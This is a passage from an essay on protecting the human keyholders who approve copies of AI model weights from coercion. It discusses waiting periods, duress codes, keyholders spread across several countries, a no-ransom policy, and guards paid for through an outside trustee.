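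A waiting period gives people time to discover that someone approved a request under threat. Ordekian and colleagues found two cases in which attackers forced a victim to start a transfer through an exchange, but a 24-hour delay let the victim stop it. The delay may need to be longer, because CertiK describes kidnappers in Malaysia who held a man for four days in April 2026. Someone independent could also meet each keyholder who approved a copy of the weights, in person and away from home, before the copy leaves the company's machines.

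A keyholder could also have a second PIN, called a duress code. If she entered it, her device would appear to accept the approval, but the system would count it as a refusal and alert an outside security team. If exports always take several days, the delay would help hide the alarm, because an attacker wouldn't expect an immediate result. Jeremy Clark and Urs Hengartner pointed out in 2008 that attackers who know about such codes can force a victim to enter both PINs. The first use of the duress code should therefore freeze her share until the security team confirms that she is safe, whatever she enters afterwards.

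Duress codes won't help if a keyholder is too frightened to use them, for example because someone has threatened to hurt her child next month. She would need a way to withdraw from a decision without telling the company why, so that a deputy could take her place.

Keyholders in several countries would be harder for one gang or government to coerce. With a 4-of-7 quorum, a company could limit each country to three keyholders. A government that controlled all three could neither approve nor block a request on its own. With a 5-of-7 quorum, the limit would have to be two, because three refusals would block a request.

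Attackers might still hold one keyholder hostage and demand that the others approve. The panel could announce in advance that it would never release a model as ransom and would freeze a hostage's share. Keyholders might break that promise to save a colleague's life, so the promise would be more believable if approvals had to come from people who didn't know one another.

Keyholders may also need guards, alarms and help removing their addresses from the internet. The Marshals who protect federal judges are part of the executive branch, and President Trump, who heads it, has publicly attacked judges who ruled against him. A White House spokeswoman said the administration cared deeply about judges' safety, according to The Daily Record's *Dozens of federal judges describe intensifying threats in new report* (2026). But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has proposed a commission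 to study moving judges' security to the judiciary. An AI company should keep keyholders' protection independent of its leadership by paying for it through an outside trustee. If the company's own security office supplied the guards, leadership could learn each keyholder's movements and withdraw protection from anyone who refused a request.
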